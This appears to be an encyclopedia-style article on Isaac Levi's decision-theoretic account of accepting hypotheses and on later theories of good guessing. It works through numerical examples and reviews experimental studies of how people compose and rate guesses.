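Levi agreed with Hempel that accepting a hypothesis is a choice, and that the aims of inquiry determine what each outcome is worth. He set out his account in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), then changed it slightly in *Information and inference* (1967) after discussions with Hintikka and Pietarinen in Helsinki. The account reflects a general view that Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, describes as the unity of practical and theoretical reasoning. On this view, both kinds of reasoning follow the same principles of rational choice and differ only in their goals. Levi thought the goals of inquiry are to avoid error and to gain valuable information.

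### Suspending judgment in part

The choice begins with a question, which Levi represents as a partition. In *Potential Answers*, Olsson (2006) gives the example of someone who wants to predict whether a liquid will be red, white or blue after a chemical reaction, because the experiment is difficult or expensive to run.

This person has eight options. Three name a single colour, and three leave two colours open, such as "red or white". One leaves all three open, which amounts to suspending judgment completely. The last is a contradiction, such as "both red and white", which Levi includes to explain what is wrong with choosing it.

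Earlier theories of this kind, including one that Levi published in 1962, left out the two-colour options, so one either named a colour or concluded nothing. Levi came to think that doubt is rarely all or nothing. In a 2004 book, he considers an election with three candidates and says that anyone who insists on naming a winner should have to show why leaving two candidates open would be worse.

For Levi, an inquirer who accepts a conclusion becomes certain of it and stops treating the excluded possibilities as possible. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, explains that this certainty doesn't have to be permanent, because the inquirer may later find a good reason to give the belief up. Levi has a separate theory of when to give up a belief, which Rott (2006), in *The value of truth and the value of information*, considers less successful than Levi's theory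 of when to add one.

### From a weighted average to a rejection rule

Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, scores each option h on truth and on information. The truth score T is 1 if h is true and 0 if it is false. The information score is

Cont(h) = 1 − M(h),

where M gives each possibility a number, the numbers add up to 1, and M(h) is the sum for the possibilities that h leaves open. If each of the three colours has an M of 1/3, then "red" has a Cont of 2/3, "red or white" has 1/3, and the empty answer has 0. The utility of accepting h is a weighted average of the two scores:

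αT + (1 − α)Cont(h).

Levi requires every truth to be worth at least as much as any error. The least valuable truth is the empty answer, which is worth α. The most valuable error is the contradiction, which has a Cont of 1 and is worth 1 − α. So α must be at least 0.5.

The inquirer doesn't know whether h is true, so the expected utility has the credence in h, written Q(h), in place of T:

αQ(h) + (1 − α)(1 − M(h)).

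We can subtract 1 − α from every option's score and divide by α without changing which option is best. That leaves

Q(h) − qM(h), where q = (1 − α)/α.

Levi calls q the inquirer's boldness. If α is 1, only truth matters and q is 0. If α is 0.8, q is 0.25, and if α is 0.5, the lowest value permitted, q is 1. In 1967 Levi called q the "degree of caution", even though a higher value means less caution. He later changed the name to "boldness" at Richard Jeffrey's suggestion.

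Levi adds the value of information to the value of truth, so content doesn't cancel as it did under Hempel's measure, and the difference in value between being right and being wrong is the same for every answer.

The formula also leads to a simple procedure. Both Q and M add up over possibilities, so the score of a conclusion is the sum of Q(x) − qM(x) for every possibility x that it leaves open. Each possibility contributes the same amount whichever others we keep. To get the highest total, we keep those that contribute a positive amount and drop those that contribute a negative one. This is Levi's rejection rule:

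reject x exactly when Q(x) < qM(x).

Levi keeps any possibility that contributes exactly zero to the score, so when several conclusions tie for best, the inquirer adopts the weakest.

### The colour of the liquid

In Olsson's example, the credences are 0.90 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue, and each colour has an M of 1/3. The table gives Q(h) − qM(h) for all eight options at two levels of boldness.

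| Conclusion | Credence | Score at q = 0.3 | Score at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Red or white | 0.99 | 0.790 | 0.857 |
| Red or blue | 0.91 | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| Red, white or blue | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| A contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 0.09 | −0.010 | 0.023 |
| Blue | 0.01 | −0.090 | −0.057 |
| White or blue | 0.10 | −0.100 | −0.033 |

With a boldness of 0.3, the best conclusion is "red", and the person can settle the matter without running the experiment. Lowering the boldness to 0.2 changes the best conclusion to "red or white", and the experiment may still be worth running. The rejection rule gives the same results with less arithmetic. At q = 0.3 we drop any colour with a credence below 0.1, so we drop white and blue. At q = 0.2 the cutoff falls to 0.067, so we drop only blue.

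If the only options at q = 0.2 were to name a colour or to suspend judgment completely, the best choice would be "red", which scores 0.833 against 0.800 for suspending judgment. Someone who can also answer "red or white" does better by choosing that less risky partial answer.

A person rejects blue once their boldness q is above 0.03 and white once it is above 0.27. They never reject red, because that would take a q above 2.7. Levi uses these thresholds to define a second kind of degree of belief, which is higher the less boldness a conclusion requires. It is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 for "not blue" and 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 for "not white". "Red" combines those two claims and gets the lower of the two values, 0.73. In contrast, the credence in "red" is 0.90, which is lower than the credence in either "not blue" (0.99) or "not white" (0.91).

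Levi also allows the inquirer to apply the rule repeatedly, which can change the result. After dropping blue at q = 0.2, the person has credences of 0.909 in red and 0.091 in white, and each remaining colour has an M of 1/2. The cutoff is now 0.1, so the person also drops white and concludes "red", even though "red" initially scored lower than "red or white". The result changes because dropping white now provides half of the available information instead of a third, while the credence in white has hardly risen. Levi suggests treating the whole sequence as a single step under a different rule. If so, the same q represents a bolder attitude under the repeated rule than under the original one.

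### Lotteries and the limit on boldness

If each ticket in the thousand-ticket lottery has an M of 0.001, equal to its chance of winning, it contributes 0.001 × (1 − q), which is above zero whenever q is below 1. We therefore don't reject any ticket as a possible winner, and conclude only that one of them will win. At q = 0.9, that empty answer scores 0.1 and "ticket 1 loses" scores 0.0999. At q = 1, all the options score 0, and we again suspend judgment under the rule for ties. The lottery paradox doesn't arise, because the inquirer adopts one conclusion about the whole lottery rather than a separate one about each ticket.

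If q were above 1, every ticket would contribute a negative amount, so we would reject them all and contradict our belief that one will win. More generally, the empty answer scores 1 − q and a contradiction scores 0, so anyone with a q above 1 would rather contradict themselves than suspend judgment.

If q is 1 or less, the rule never rejects every possibility. Rejecting them all would require Q(x) < qM(x) for every x. The values of Q add up to 1, and so do the values of M, so adding up both sides would give 1 < q.

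### Why Levi separates information from credence

When q is 0, every conclusion's score equals its credence, so the empty answer always scores highest. Levi infers that high probability alone can never justify a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

Levi wants a conclusion that the inquirer can believe together with everything that follows from it. The alternative of accepting whatever has a credence above some threshold doesn't always provide one. With a threshold of 0.905 in the liquid example, we would accept "red or white" at 0.99 and "red or blue" at 0.91 but not "red" at 0.90, even though "red" follows from the other two together.

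This argument will not persuade people who, like Jeffrey, don't want scientists to accept hypotheses at all. Levi (2007) claims in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* only that if evidence ever justifies going beyond what we are certain of, the support it gives a conclusion cannot be a probability.

So an inquirer needs some other reason to take risks, and Levi finds it in the value of information. Popper, Carnap and Bar-Hillel had measured information by improbability. M has the mathematical form of a probability but doesn't measure how likely anything is, and Levi insists that it generally differs from Q. If the two were equal, every conclusion would score (1 − q)Q(h), and the empty answer would be best at any q below 1.

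Levi also doesn't take M from the credences the inquirer had before the latest evidence, which with q = 1 would give Hintikka and Pietarinen's rule. One of his reasons is that their rule can give one answer two scores. Suppose the person in the treaty example had a credence of 0.5 in Paris and, independently, 0.9 in dry weather, and then learns that the day was dry. "Paris" and "Paris, on a dry day" now add the same thing to what the person knows, and both have a credence of 0.5. But their earlier credences were 0.5 and 0.45, so the rule gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.05.

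M reflects what the inquirer wants from an answer. According to Olsson, what Levi counts as informational value includes simplicity and explanatory power. M(x) measures how much informational value the inquirer gains by rejecting x, so a possibility they would find especially valuable gets a low M.

When answers differ in M, a person following the rule can reject a more probable answer and keep a less probable one. Suppose that blue would have great theoretical interest, so that M is 0.04 for blue, 0.46 for white and 0.50 for red. At q = 0.2 the cutoffs are 0.008 for blue, 0.092 for white and 0.10 for red. Blue has a credence of 0.01, so it stays, and white has a credence of 0.09, so it is rejected. The conclusion is "red or blue", even though white is nine times as likely as blue. The person keeps blue open because ruling it out would add little information and would mean giving up a valuable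 answer.

Some philosophers would avoid such clashes by supposing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Levi calls this "fatuous optimism", because nature is simple in some respects and not in others. He also objects to making explanation or simplicity the only aim. Anyone who wanted only information would do best to accept a contradiction. Even if we exclude contradictions, that person would have to pick a complete answer every time, with no reason to suspend judgment when two answers were equally good.

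### Does "red or white" answer the question?

Levi calls all his options potential answers to the inquirer's question. Olsson objects that someone who asks what colour the liquid will be doesn't get an answer by learning that it will be red or white. Calling "red, white or blue" an answer is even odder, because the inquirer already knew that. Olsson reconstructs three defences from Levi's writings.

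One possibility is that the inquirer is really asking a more modest question, which is what strongest conclusion the present evidence justifies. "Red or white" can be a complete answer to that question. But Olsson replies that answering the modest question does not answer the original one. Levi himself wrote in 1967 that an inquirer who has not yet reached a complete answer will keep looking for evidence if it costs almost nothing.

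In later works, Levi simply made it a principle that suspending judgment between potential answers is also a potential answer. His remarks about the election only partly support this principle. They give a good reason to include "X or Y" among the things a person may conclude, but they don't show that it answers the question of who will win.

The remaining defence is that by "potential answers" Levi means partial answers. "Red or white" excludes blue, so it brings the inquirer closer to knowing the colour. Olsson accepts this for every option except complete suspension of judgment, which excludes nothing. He advises keeping all the options but no longer calling them all potential answers, since the rest of the theory doesn't depend on the name.

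This settles most of the dispute, but not how much a partial answer is worth. Levi assumes that rejecting a possibility adds the same informational value whichever others the inquirer has already rejected. With equal values of M, narrowing three colours to two is worth as much as narrowing two to one. Someone who has to order a matching label for the bottle might disagree, because knowing that the liquid won't be blue helps little until they know which colour it will be.

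In the treaty example, this assumption prevents the person from concluding "Paris" with a single use of the rule. If each city has an M of 1/4, the cutoff is q/4, which is never above 0.25. The person drops Berlin when q is above 0.2 and Geneva when it is above 0.6, but never drops Vienna, which has a credence of 0.30. The strongest conclusion they can reach is therefore "Paris or Vienna". Repeating the rule gives "Paris" when q is above 0.75, because two cities are then left and Vienna's new credence of 0.375 is below the new cutoff of q/2.

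### Choosing the boldness, the values and the partition

An inquirer can use Levi's theory to decide what to conclude only after choosing q, M and a partition, and the theory gives little guidance on those choices. Tamminga notes that boldness varies with the context, and the only general limits on it are 0 and 1. In the liquid example, values within those limits support three different conclusions. The inquirer can still report how much boldness each conclusion requires, so that readers can decide whether it is too much. For example, "red" requires a boldness above 0.27.

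The choice of M is even freer. Levi says M could reflect how well a hypothesis suits someone's political or theological agenda. His reply to a related complaint suggests how he would defend this freedom. He proposes that two inquirers who disagree should begin an experiment with credences that don't yet lead them to reject any hypothesis, which for the three colours at q = 0.3 means a credence of at least 0.1 in each. Critics may say that this starting point depends on M, and Levi answers that making M explicit lets us keep such bias "under critical control". That is a fair defence of stating one's values openly, but it gives two people with different values no way to agree on what to conclude.

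If we give every possibility the same M, Cont is the same as the counting measure, so the conclusion depends on how finely we divide the question. Skipper's *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* uses a golf tournament to raise this problem for a different theory, but it affects Levi's too. Tiger Woods has a 0.98 chance of winning, Phil Mickelson has 0.01, and all the other players together have 0.01. With these three possibilities and q = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.1 and the conclusion is "Woods". If we instead list the others separately, as 100 players with a chance of 0.0001 each, there are 102 possibilities, the cutoff falls to about 0.003, and the conclusion becomes "Woods or Mickelson".

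Levi can reply that M need not be equal for all complete answers. If Woods and Mickelson keep an M of 1/3 each and the other 100 players share the remaining third, we still reject Mickelson and all the others. But naming one of those 100 players has a Cont of 0.997, compared with 0.667 for naming Woods, although both answers name a single winner. We can't keep M equal for all complete answers and keep it unchanged when we split one of them.

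Changing the question can make an even bigger difference. Levi's inquirer concludes nothing when asked which of 1,000 lottery tickets will win. But if the question is whether ticket 1 will win, the only possibilities are "it wins" and "it loses", each with an M of 1/2. With q = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.25, so the inquirer becomes certain that ticket 1 will lose. The same reasoning applies to any other ticket. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, defends Levi by forbidding the inquirer to accept answers to different questions at the same time. The inquirer must take the tickets one by one and revise their credences after each.

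That prevents a contradiction, but the result is as arbitrary as when we applied Hempel's rule to one ticket at a time. At q = 0.5, the inquirer stops when four tickets remain, and which four depends only on the order. Levi's theory does better when the inquirer asks about the whole lottery at once, but it doesn't require them to ask that question.

Olsson also points out that Levi counts any true full belief as knowledge, so someone who correctly concludes that their own ticket will lose would know it before the draw. He thinks this conflicts with common sense, but he blames Levi's definition of knowledge, not the rejection rule.

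### Answers that score below a contradiction

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, point out that Levi's formula can rank a possible answer below a contradiction. In their example, Latif has a 0.38 chance of going to Yale, and the question is whether he will go there. With equal values of M, the answer "yes" scores 0.38 − q/2, which is negative when q is above 0.76, while a contradiction always scores 0. An inquirer with a boldness of 0.8 would have to rank "He'll go to Yale, and he won't" above "He'll go to Yale". In the liquid example, "white" also scores below a contradiction at q = 0.3.

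This objection doesn't affect what Levi's inquirer concludes. With q no higher than 1, some answer always does at least as well as a contradiction, and the tie-breaking rule excludes the contradiction. We could also remove contradictions from the list of options without changing any other score. The objection matters more if the formula is meant to explain how people rank answers they would not choose, which is what Dorst and Mandelkern want from a theory of guessing. Levi suggested that his account could do this too, but here it gives an implausible ranking.

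Dorst and Mandelkern also object to how Levi treats ties. His rule never lets us conclude that a fair coin will land heads, because heads and tails both survive at any q up to 1. They think "heads" is a perfectly good guess. Levi could agree, since his rule is about what to become certain of, and nobody should be certain that a fair coin will land heads. A person can guess "heads", or "Paris" in the treaty example, while thinking the guess may well be wrong.

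## Theories of good guessing and the evidence from human answers

Guessing commits a person to less than drawing a conclusion in Levi's sense, but some guesses are still better than others. Dorst and Mandelkern use the example of Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. The only evidence about his choice is where earlier applicants with the same offers went: 38% chose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU.

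Someone with matching credences could reasonably guess "Yale", "Yale or Harvard" or "Yale, Harvard or Stanford". They could also say only what they know, that he will go to one of the four. But "Harvard", "Yale or Stanford" and "not Yale" would be strange guesses.

Dorst and Mandelkern describe several patterns in cases like this, building on work by the philosopher Ben Holguín and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A guess can be fine even if it is probably false. "Yale" is a fine guess with a credence of only 0.38, while "not Yale" sounds odd despite its credence of 0.62. A guess can leave open any number of options, but it must not skip a more probable option in favour of a less probable one, a requirement Dorst and Mandelkern call filtering. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a poor guess because it skips Harvard, even though its credence of 0.70 is higher than the 0.68 for "Yale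 or Harvard". Irrelevant additions also sound odd, as in "Yale, and it's cold in London today".

Simple rules about credence don't produce these patterns. If we allowed every answer with credence above some threshold, the threshold would have to be below 0.38 to allow "Yale", and it would then also allow "Harvard or Stanford" at 0.50. If we allowed only the most probable complete answer, we would rule out "Yale or Harvard".

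### A formula for the value of a guess

Dorst and Mandelkern give every false guess a value of 0. If Latif goes to Stanford, they think "Yale" was no better or worse than "Yale or Harvard", because both ruled out the truth. The value of a true guess depends on the share s of complete answers that it excludes, and on a number J, at least 1, for how much the guesser values informativeness. A true guess is worth J^s. A true but empty guess is therefore worth J^0 = 1, and the value of a true guess approaches J as the share it excludes approaches 1. The expected value of a guess with credence P is

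P × J^s.

The table gives the expected values of the four reasonable guesses about Latif.

| Guess | Credence | Share excluded | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best guess changes where two neighbouring guesses have equal value. The three-school guess ties with the empty one when 0.88 × J^(1/4) = 1, so the empty guess is best until J = (1/0.88)^4 = 1.67. The three-school guess is then best until J = (0.88/0.68)^4 = 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" until J = (0.68/0.38)^4 = 10.25, and "Yale" above that. At J = 10.25, naming the right school is worth 5.7 times as much as a true but empty guess.

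The other patterns also follow from the formula. "Yale or Stanford" excludes as many schools as "Yale or Harvard" but is less probable, so it has a lower expected value whatever J is. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" excludes the same three schools as "Yale" but is less probable. Of the fifteen possible answers to the question, the formula allows only the four in the table.

Levi's rule is the closest precedent for Dorst and Mandelkern's theory, but Levi adds the value of truth to the value of information, while they multiply a guess's value by its probability. A contradiction has a probability of 0, so it scores 0 on their theory, and every answer that could be true scores more.

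Dorst and Mandelkern let J vary from one question to the next, and suggest that people tend to choose a J that makes one guess stand out from its rivals. Suppose the credences were 0.40 for Yale, 0.40 for Harvard, and 0.10 each for Stanford and NYU. "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would then sound odd, because no J would make it better than "Yale, Harvard or NYU". At the right J, "Yale or Harvard" is worth 1.33 times as much as its closest rivals. Dorst and Mandelkern don't tie J to practical stakes. If somebody threatens to punch us unless we name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, we should name a number, but it needn't be our best guess about the jar.

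### A coin, a die and a golf tournament

Skipper accepts that good guesses balance accuracy against specificity, his word for informativeness, but he objects to how Dorst and Mandelkern measure it. He compares a fair coin with a fair die at J = 4. With the coin, "heads" has an expected value of 0.5 × 4^(1/2) = 1, the same as "heads or tails". With the die, naming one number has an expected value of 1/6 × 4^(5/6) = 0.53, while "any of the six" has a value of 1. The best guess about the die names four of the numbers and has an expected value of 1.06.

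Skipper finds this odd, because the evidence favours no side of the coin and no number on the die. He compares the guesser with a gambler. A fair bookmaker who pays $1 for a bet that cannot lose would pay $2 for a correct bet on heads and $6 for a correct bet on a single number. Each bet has an expected value of $1, so a risk-neutral gambler would be indifferent between them. He thinks there should also be some level of J at which a guesser is indifferent whenever all the options are equally probable.

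Skipper's other objection is that the number of other players in a golf tournament shouldn't affect whether "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson". He uses the example that also caused trouble for Levi's rule, in which Woods has a 0.98 chance of winning, Mickelson has 0.01 and everyone else together has 0.01. If we treat the others as one option, "Woods" is better when J is above (0.99/0.98)^3, or about 1.03. If we list them as n separate options, J has to be above (0.99/0.98)^(n + 2). With J = 5, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once there are 157 other players. With a thousand, "Woods" is better only when J is above about 26,000.

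He proposes measuring specificity by

log(|Q|/c),

where |Q| is the number of complete answers to the question and c is the number that the guess leaves open. He keeps the rest of the formula, so the expected value is P × J^log(|Q|/c). With natural logarithms, this equals

P × (|Q|/c)^log J.

The factor |Q|^log J is the same for every guess about a question, so adding outsiders no longer changes which of two guesses is better. "Woods" beats "Woods or Mickelson" whenever J is above about 1.015, however many outsiders there are.

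The neutral point is J = e, about 2.72, where the expected value of a guess is P × |Q|/c. The value of a true guess is then inversely proportional to the number of options it leaves open, as in discounted accuracy, a score for classifiers. If all the options are equally probable, P is c/|Q| and every guess has an expected value of 1. If they are not, the best guess is the single most probable option, because the expected value is proportional to the average credence of the options left open. In the treaty example, that guess is "Paris".

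The two theories rank the answers in that example as follows.

| Best answer | Dorst and Mandelkern | Skipper |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | J below 1.23 | J below 1.20 |
| Paris, Vienna or Geneva | 1.23 to 1.99 | 1.20 to 1.53 |
| Paris or Vienna | 1.99 to 6.55 | 1.53 to 1.97 |
| Paris | above 6.55 | above 1.97 |

J means something different in each theory. For Dorst and Mandelkern, it is an upper limit on the value of a true guess, so with J = 5 the exact answer to a question with a thousand possible answers is worth just under 5. Skipper's measure has no upper limit, and with J = e the same answer is worth 1,000.

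Under Skipper's measure, guesses of some lengths may never be best, whatever the value of J. Suppose three horses, Ajax, Benji and Cody, have chances of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The full list is best when J is below 1.73, "Ajax or Benji" is best between 1.73 and 1.97, and "Ajax" is best above 1.97. (Skipper's draft mistakenly swaps the ranges for "Ajax" and the full list.) If Benji's chance is instead 0.26 and Cody's is 0.24, "Ajax or Benji" is never best. The full list is best until J reaches 1.88, and "Ajax" is best above that. With the same chances, Dorst and Mandelkern's formula still makes "Ajax or Benji" best when J is between 2.28 and 3.51.

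Skipper defends this result by pointing out that it is odd to include one horse and leave out another with nearly the same chance. Dorst and Mandelkern also find such guesses odd, but they think people tend to avoid them, not that a rule forbids them. The cutoff in Skipper's theory is hard to motivate on its own. If Ajax has a 0.50 chance of winning, "Ajax or Benji" can be the best guess only if Benji's chance is at least 0.274. Skipper replies that the cutoff follows from a measure he supports for other reasons.

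Skipper's golf objection is stronger when one player is an overwhelming favourite than when two players stand out. If Woods has a 0.50 chance, Mickelson has 0.40 and a hundred amateurs share the remaining 0.10, some people will find "Woods or Mickelson" more natural than they would if a single third player had that 0.10. Skipper doesn't share this intuition, but he admits that his argument isn't decisive.

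Dorst and Mandelkern can also reply that people adjust J to the question. In one contest they discuss, one candidate has a 0.90 chance of winning, another has 0.05 and 500 others have 0.0001 each. They agree that the natural guess is the favourite, but under their formula that guess is best only if J is above 600 billion. A guesser would have to value informativeness enormously in this contest and only modestly when guessing about Latif, so letting J vary doesn't fully answer Skipper's objection.

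### Doing without epistemic utility

Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, avoid this dispute by dropping epistemic utility. They allow a guess if no other guess is at least as probable and at least as specific, and better in one of these respects. Economists and engineers call the set of such options a Pareto front. In the treaty example, the front contains the four answers in the table above. "Paris or Geneva" isn't on it, because "Paris or Vienna" leaves open the same number of cities and is more probable.

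This theory needs no J, and specificity can be measured as a share or a logarithm, because both rank the guesses in the same order. It permits the same guesses as Dorst and Mandelkern's theory but doesn't choose one of them. Linnemann and Azhar suggest looking at how much each gain in specificity lowers the probability of the answer. Going from three cities to two lowers it by 0.15, and going from two to one lowers it by a further 0.30. Whether either drop is too large depends on some other value that the guesser brings to the question, so the rate at which to trade probability for specificity still has to come from outside the theory.

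They also consider how thinking harder before answering can improve a guess without sacrificing probability or specificity. Their example is estimating how many piano tuners work in Chicago. A cautious first guess might be between 10 and 10,000. But suppose the city has 3 million people in households of four, one household in fifty has a piano, and each piano needs three tunings a year. That makes 45,000 tunings a year. A tuner who does three a day for 150 days a year does 450, so the city needs about 100 tuners. This calculation may make "between 50 and 200" more probable for the guesser, who now has better credences and can give a narrower answer without taking a greater risk.

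### Guessing both "Yale" and "not Yale"

On all these theories, how good a guess is depends on the question it answers. "Will Latif go to Yale?" has two answers, each of which excludes half the possibilities, so "no" is the better guess because it is more probable. Someone who guesses "Yale" when asked where Latif will go can therefore guess "not Yale" when asked whether he will go there. Teague argues in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* that this is hard to accept, because yes-or-no questions are often steps towards answering a larger one. For example, a detective trying to find out who the murderer is may begin by asking whether it was the butler.

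If we work through Latif's schools in this way, we first guess "no" for Yale. Setting Yale aside raises the credence in Harvard to 0.30/0.62 = 0.48, so we again guess "no". Setting Harvard aside as well raises the credence in Stanford to 0.20/0.32 = 0.63, so we guess "yes". We end up with Stanford, only the third most probable school, although our best guess at the start could have been "Yale".

Dorst and Mandelkern can say that the two guesses don't conflict because they answer different questions. They observe that if a friend hears us guess "Yale" and asks "So, do you think he'll go to Yale?", we would naturally say yes, and they suggest that when we do, we are still answering the original question. Teague thinks this doesn't remove the tension, because the two questions have an answer in common, and proposes that our guess about a question should be compatible with our guesses about its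 parts.

That requirement causes a problem whichever guess we give up. If we keep "Yale", we have to answer "yes" to a question where "no" is much more likely to be right. If we keep "no", we can't name Yale, and by the same reasoning we can't name any other school, since all four have credences below one half. The tension is less serious if we can guess "not Yale" without ruling Yale out. The sequence above ends with Stanford only because we treated each guess as settled, which a guesser doesn't have to do.

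### Preferring a narrow miss to a wide hit

These theories mostly rely on the authors' own sense of which guesses sound reasonable. In 1995 the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster tested a similar idea by showing people a true answer and two interval estimates of it, and asking which estimate was better. They found that people's choices balanced accuracy against narrowness. Their model gives each interval the penalty

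|t − m|/w + α log w,

where t is the truth, m is the middle of the interval, w is its width and α is the weight on narrowness. The interval with the lower penalty is better.

The original data are lost, but Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) ran a new version with 98 people in the United States, reported in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*. For each of 20 questions, participants imagined that two research assistants had each estimated a quantity, and chose the better estimate. Here are three of the questions.

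| Question | True answer | Narrower estimate | Wider estimate | Chose the narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many countries are in the UN? | 193 | 165 to 185 | 40 to 300 | 76% |
| Monthly salary of the Fed chairman? | $16,900 | $18,000 to $22,000 | $4,000 to $35,000 | 75% |
| How long is a horse pregnant? | 11 months | 7 to 9 months | 12 to 30 months | 60% |

For the questions about the UN and the Fed chairman, only the wider estimate contains the true answer, but most people still chose the narrower one. Yaniv and Foster's formula accounts for this by giving the narrower estimate a lower penalty. With α = 0.49, the value that best fits the new data, the penalties for the UN question are 18/20 + 0.49 × log 20 = 2.37 for "165 to 185" and 23/260 + 0.49 × log 260 = 2.81 for "40 to 300". Across the 20 questions, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.915 with the proportion of people choosing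 each estimate. A rule that only checks whether the interval contains the truth had a correlation of 0.155.

Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can't explain these choices, because it scores any true guess above any false one. They could reply that their theory is about choosing a guess before knowing the truth, whereas the participants judged guesses afterwards. The participants may also have been judging the assistants. Quillien and colleagues give the example of someone who says that Mount Everest is 8,880 to 8,885 metres high. The true height is 8,849 metres, but nobody would get so close without knowing something about the mountain.

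### Guesses about coloured balls

Quillien and colleagues also tested which guesses people make before they know the answer. Participants saw a box of 12 balls in up to four colours and completed the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be:" by clicking on one or more colours. The researchers recruited 98 people and excluded 34 who failed an attention check. The other 64 each made guesses about 13 boxes.

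Of their guesses, 98% were on the Pareto front, compared with the 41% expected from random clicking. People hardly ever named a colour while leaving out a more common one. This is good evidence for filtering, and for the part of the theory that Linnemann and Azhar keep. The number of colours people named varied much more. Quillien (2025) reports in *Experimenting With Guesses*, a post about this study on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, that most people named one colour when nine balls had the same colour, and almost everyone named all four when there were three balls of each. When there were six balls of one colour, three of another, two of a third and one of the fourth, about half named one colour and half named two.

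The researchers explain these guesses with a theory of their own, in which a guess is a compressed summary of the speaker's credences. A listener who hears "red or green" can infer that red and green are more probable than the other colours, but has no reason to rank one above the other. The theory assumes that the listener treats each colour in the guess as γ times as probable as each colour left out, for some γ above 1. With γ = 4, "red or green" suggests probabilities of 0.4 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.1 for each of the other two. The best guess is the one that suggests probabilities closest to the speaker's own. If P is the speaker's credence in a colour and Q is the probability that the listener infers, the distance is the sum over all colours of

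P × log(P/Q),

a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

This theory gives a different reason to avoid empty answers. If nine of the twelve balls are red, "red, green, yellow or blue" is certain to be true, but it suggests that the four colours are about equally common.

The theories give different results for a box with five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue. The table gives the distance for γ = 2, which is close to the value that best fits the data. For each of the other theories, it gives the expected values for one choice of J.

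| Guess | Chance of being right | Distance (lower is better) | Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 5 | Skipper, J = 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.42 | 0.056 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Red or green | 0.67 | 0.065 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Red, green or yellow | 0.92 | 0.046 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0.121 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Red or green" wrongly suggests that green is more common than yellow, so it is a worse summary than either the shorter or the longer guess. Most participants named either one colour or three. Quillien and colleagues prove that Dorst and Mandelkern's formula rules out this preference for anyone with a fixed J, because anyone who prefers one colour to two must then also prefer two to three.

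A group can still divide in this way if its members have different values of J. Those with a J above 6.55 would name one colour, and those with a J between 1.42 and 3.57 would name three. Stronger evidence comes from a separate study in which people rated guesses on a scale from 1 to 9. For a box with nine balls of one colour and one of each of the others, some individuals rated both the one-colour and four-colour guesses above the two-colour and three-colour guesses.

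These results count against Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, but not against every tradeoff between accuracy and specificity. Quillien and colleagues didn't test Skipper's version. As the table shows, that version can also rank "red or green" below both of its neighbours, and for this box it doesn't make "red or green" the best guess at any value of J.

For the whole group, the compression theory predicted the proportion of people making each guess slightly better than Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, with correlations of 0.964 and 0.929 respectively. But the formula was clearly the best fit for 27 individuals, and the compression theory for only 15. This may be partly because each extra colour took an extra click, and some people always named just one colour. The word "probably" in the sentence may also have discouraged people from naming all four, since it is odd to say that something certain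 will probably happen.

How people treat empty answers also depends on whether researchers ask them to compose guesses or rate them. They seldom gave an empty answer when composing their own guesses. But in the two rating studies combined, a rule based only on a guess's probability was the best fit for 38 of the 77 participants, and many of those 38 gave the highest rating to the empty guess that named every colour.

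In another study, 36 people saw a guess by someone called Bill and had to work out which of two boxes he had been looking at. Their answers correlated at 0.81 with predictions based on the guesses people made in the earlier study. They drew strong conclusions even when Bill named all four colours, a guess that would be true of either box. A listener can therefore learn something about the speaker's evidence from a guess that gives no information about the next ball's colour, in this case that no colour was much more common than the rest.

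### Linda the bank teller

Theories of guessing may also explain a famous mistake about probability. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman told people about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people (85%) chose the second option. Their choice is an example of the conjunction fallacy, because "A and B" can never be more probable than A.

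Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people answer as if they were choosing the better guess. Suppose the question is whether Linda is a feminist and whether she is a bank teller, which gives four possibilities. "Bank teller" excludes two of them and "feminist bank teller" excludes three. The longer description is the better guess when

P(feminist and bank teller) × J^(3/4) > P(bank teller) × J^(1/2).

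Dividing both sides by P(bank teller) × J^(3/4) shows that this holds when the probability that Linda is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller, is above 1/J^(1/4). If that probability is 0.8, J only has to be above 2.44. Neither description is a good guess overall, since "a feminist and not a bank teller", which wasn't one of the choices, excludes just as much and is far more probable.

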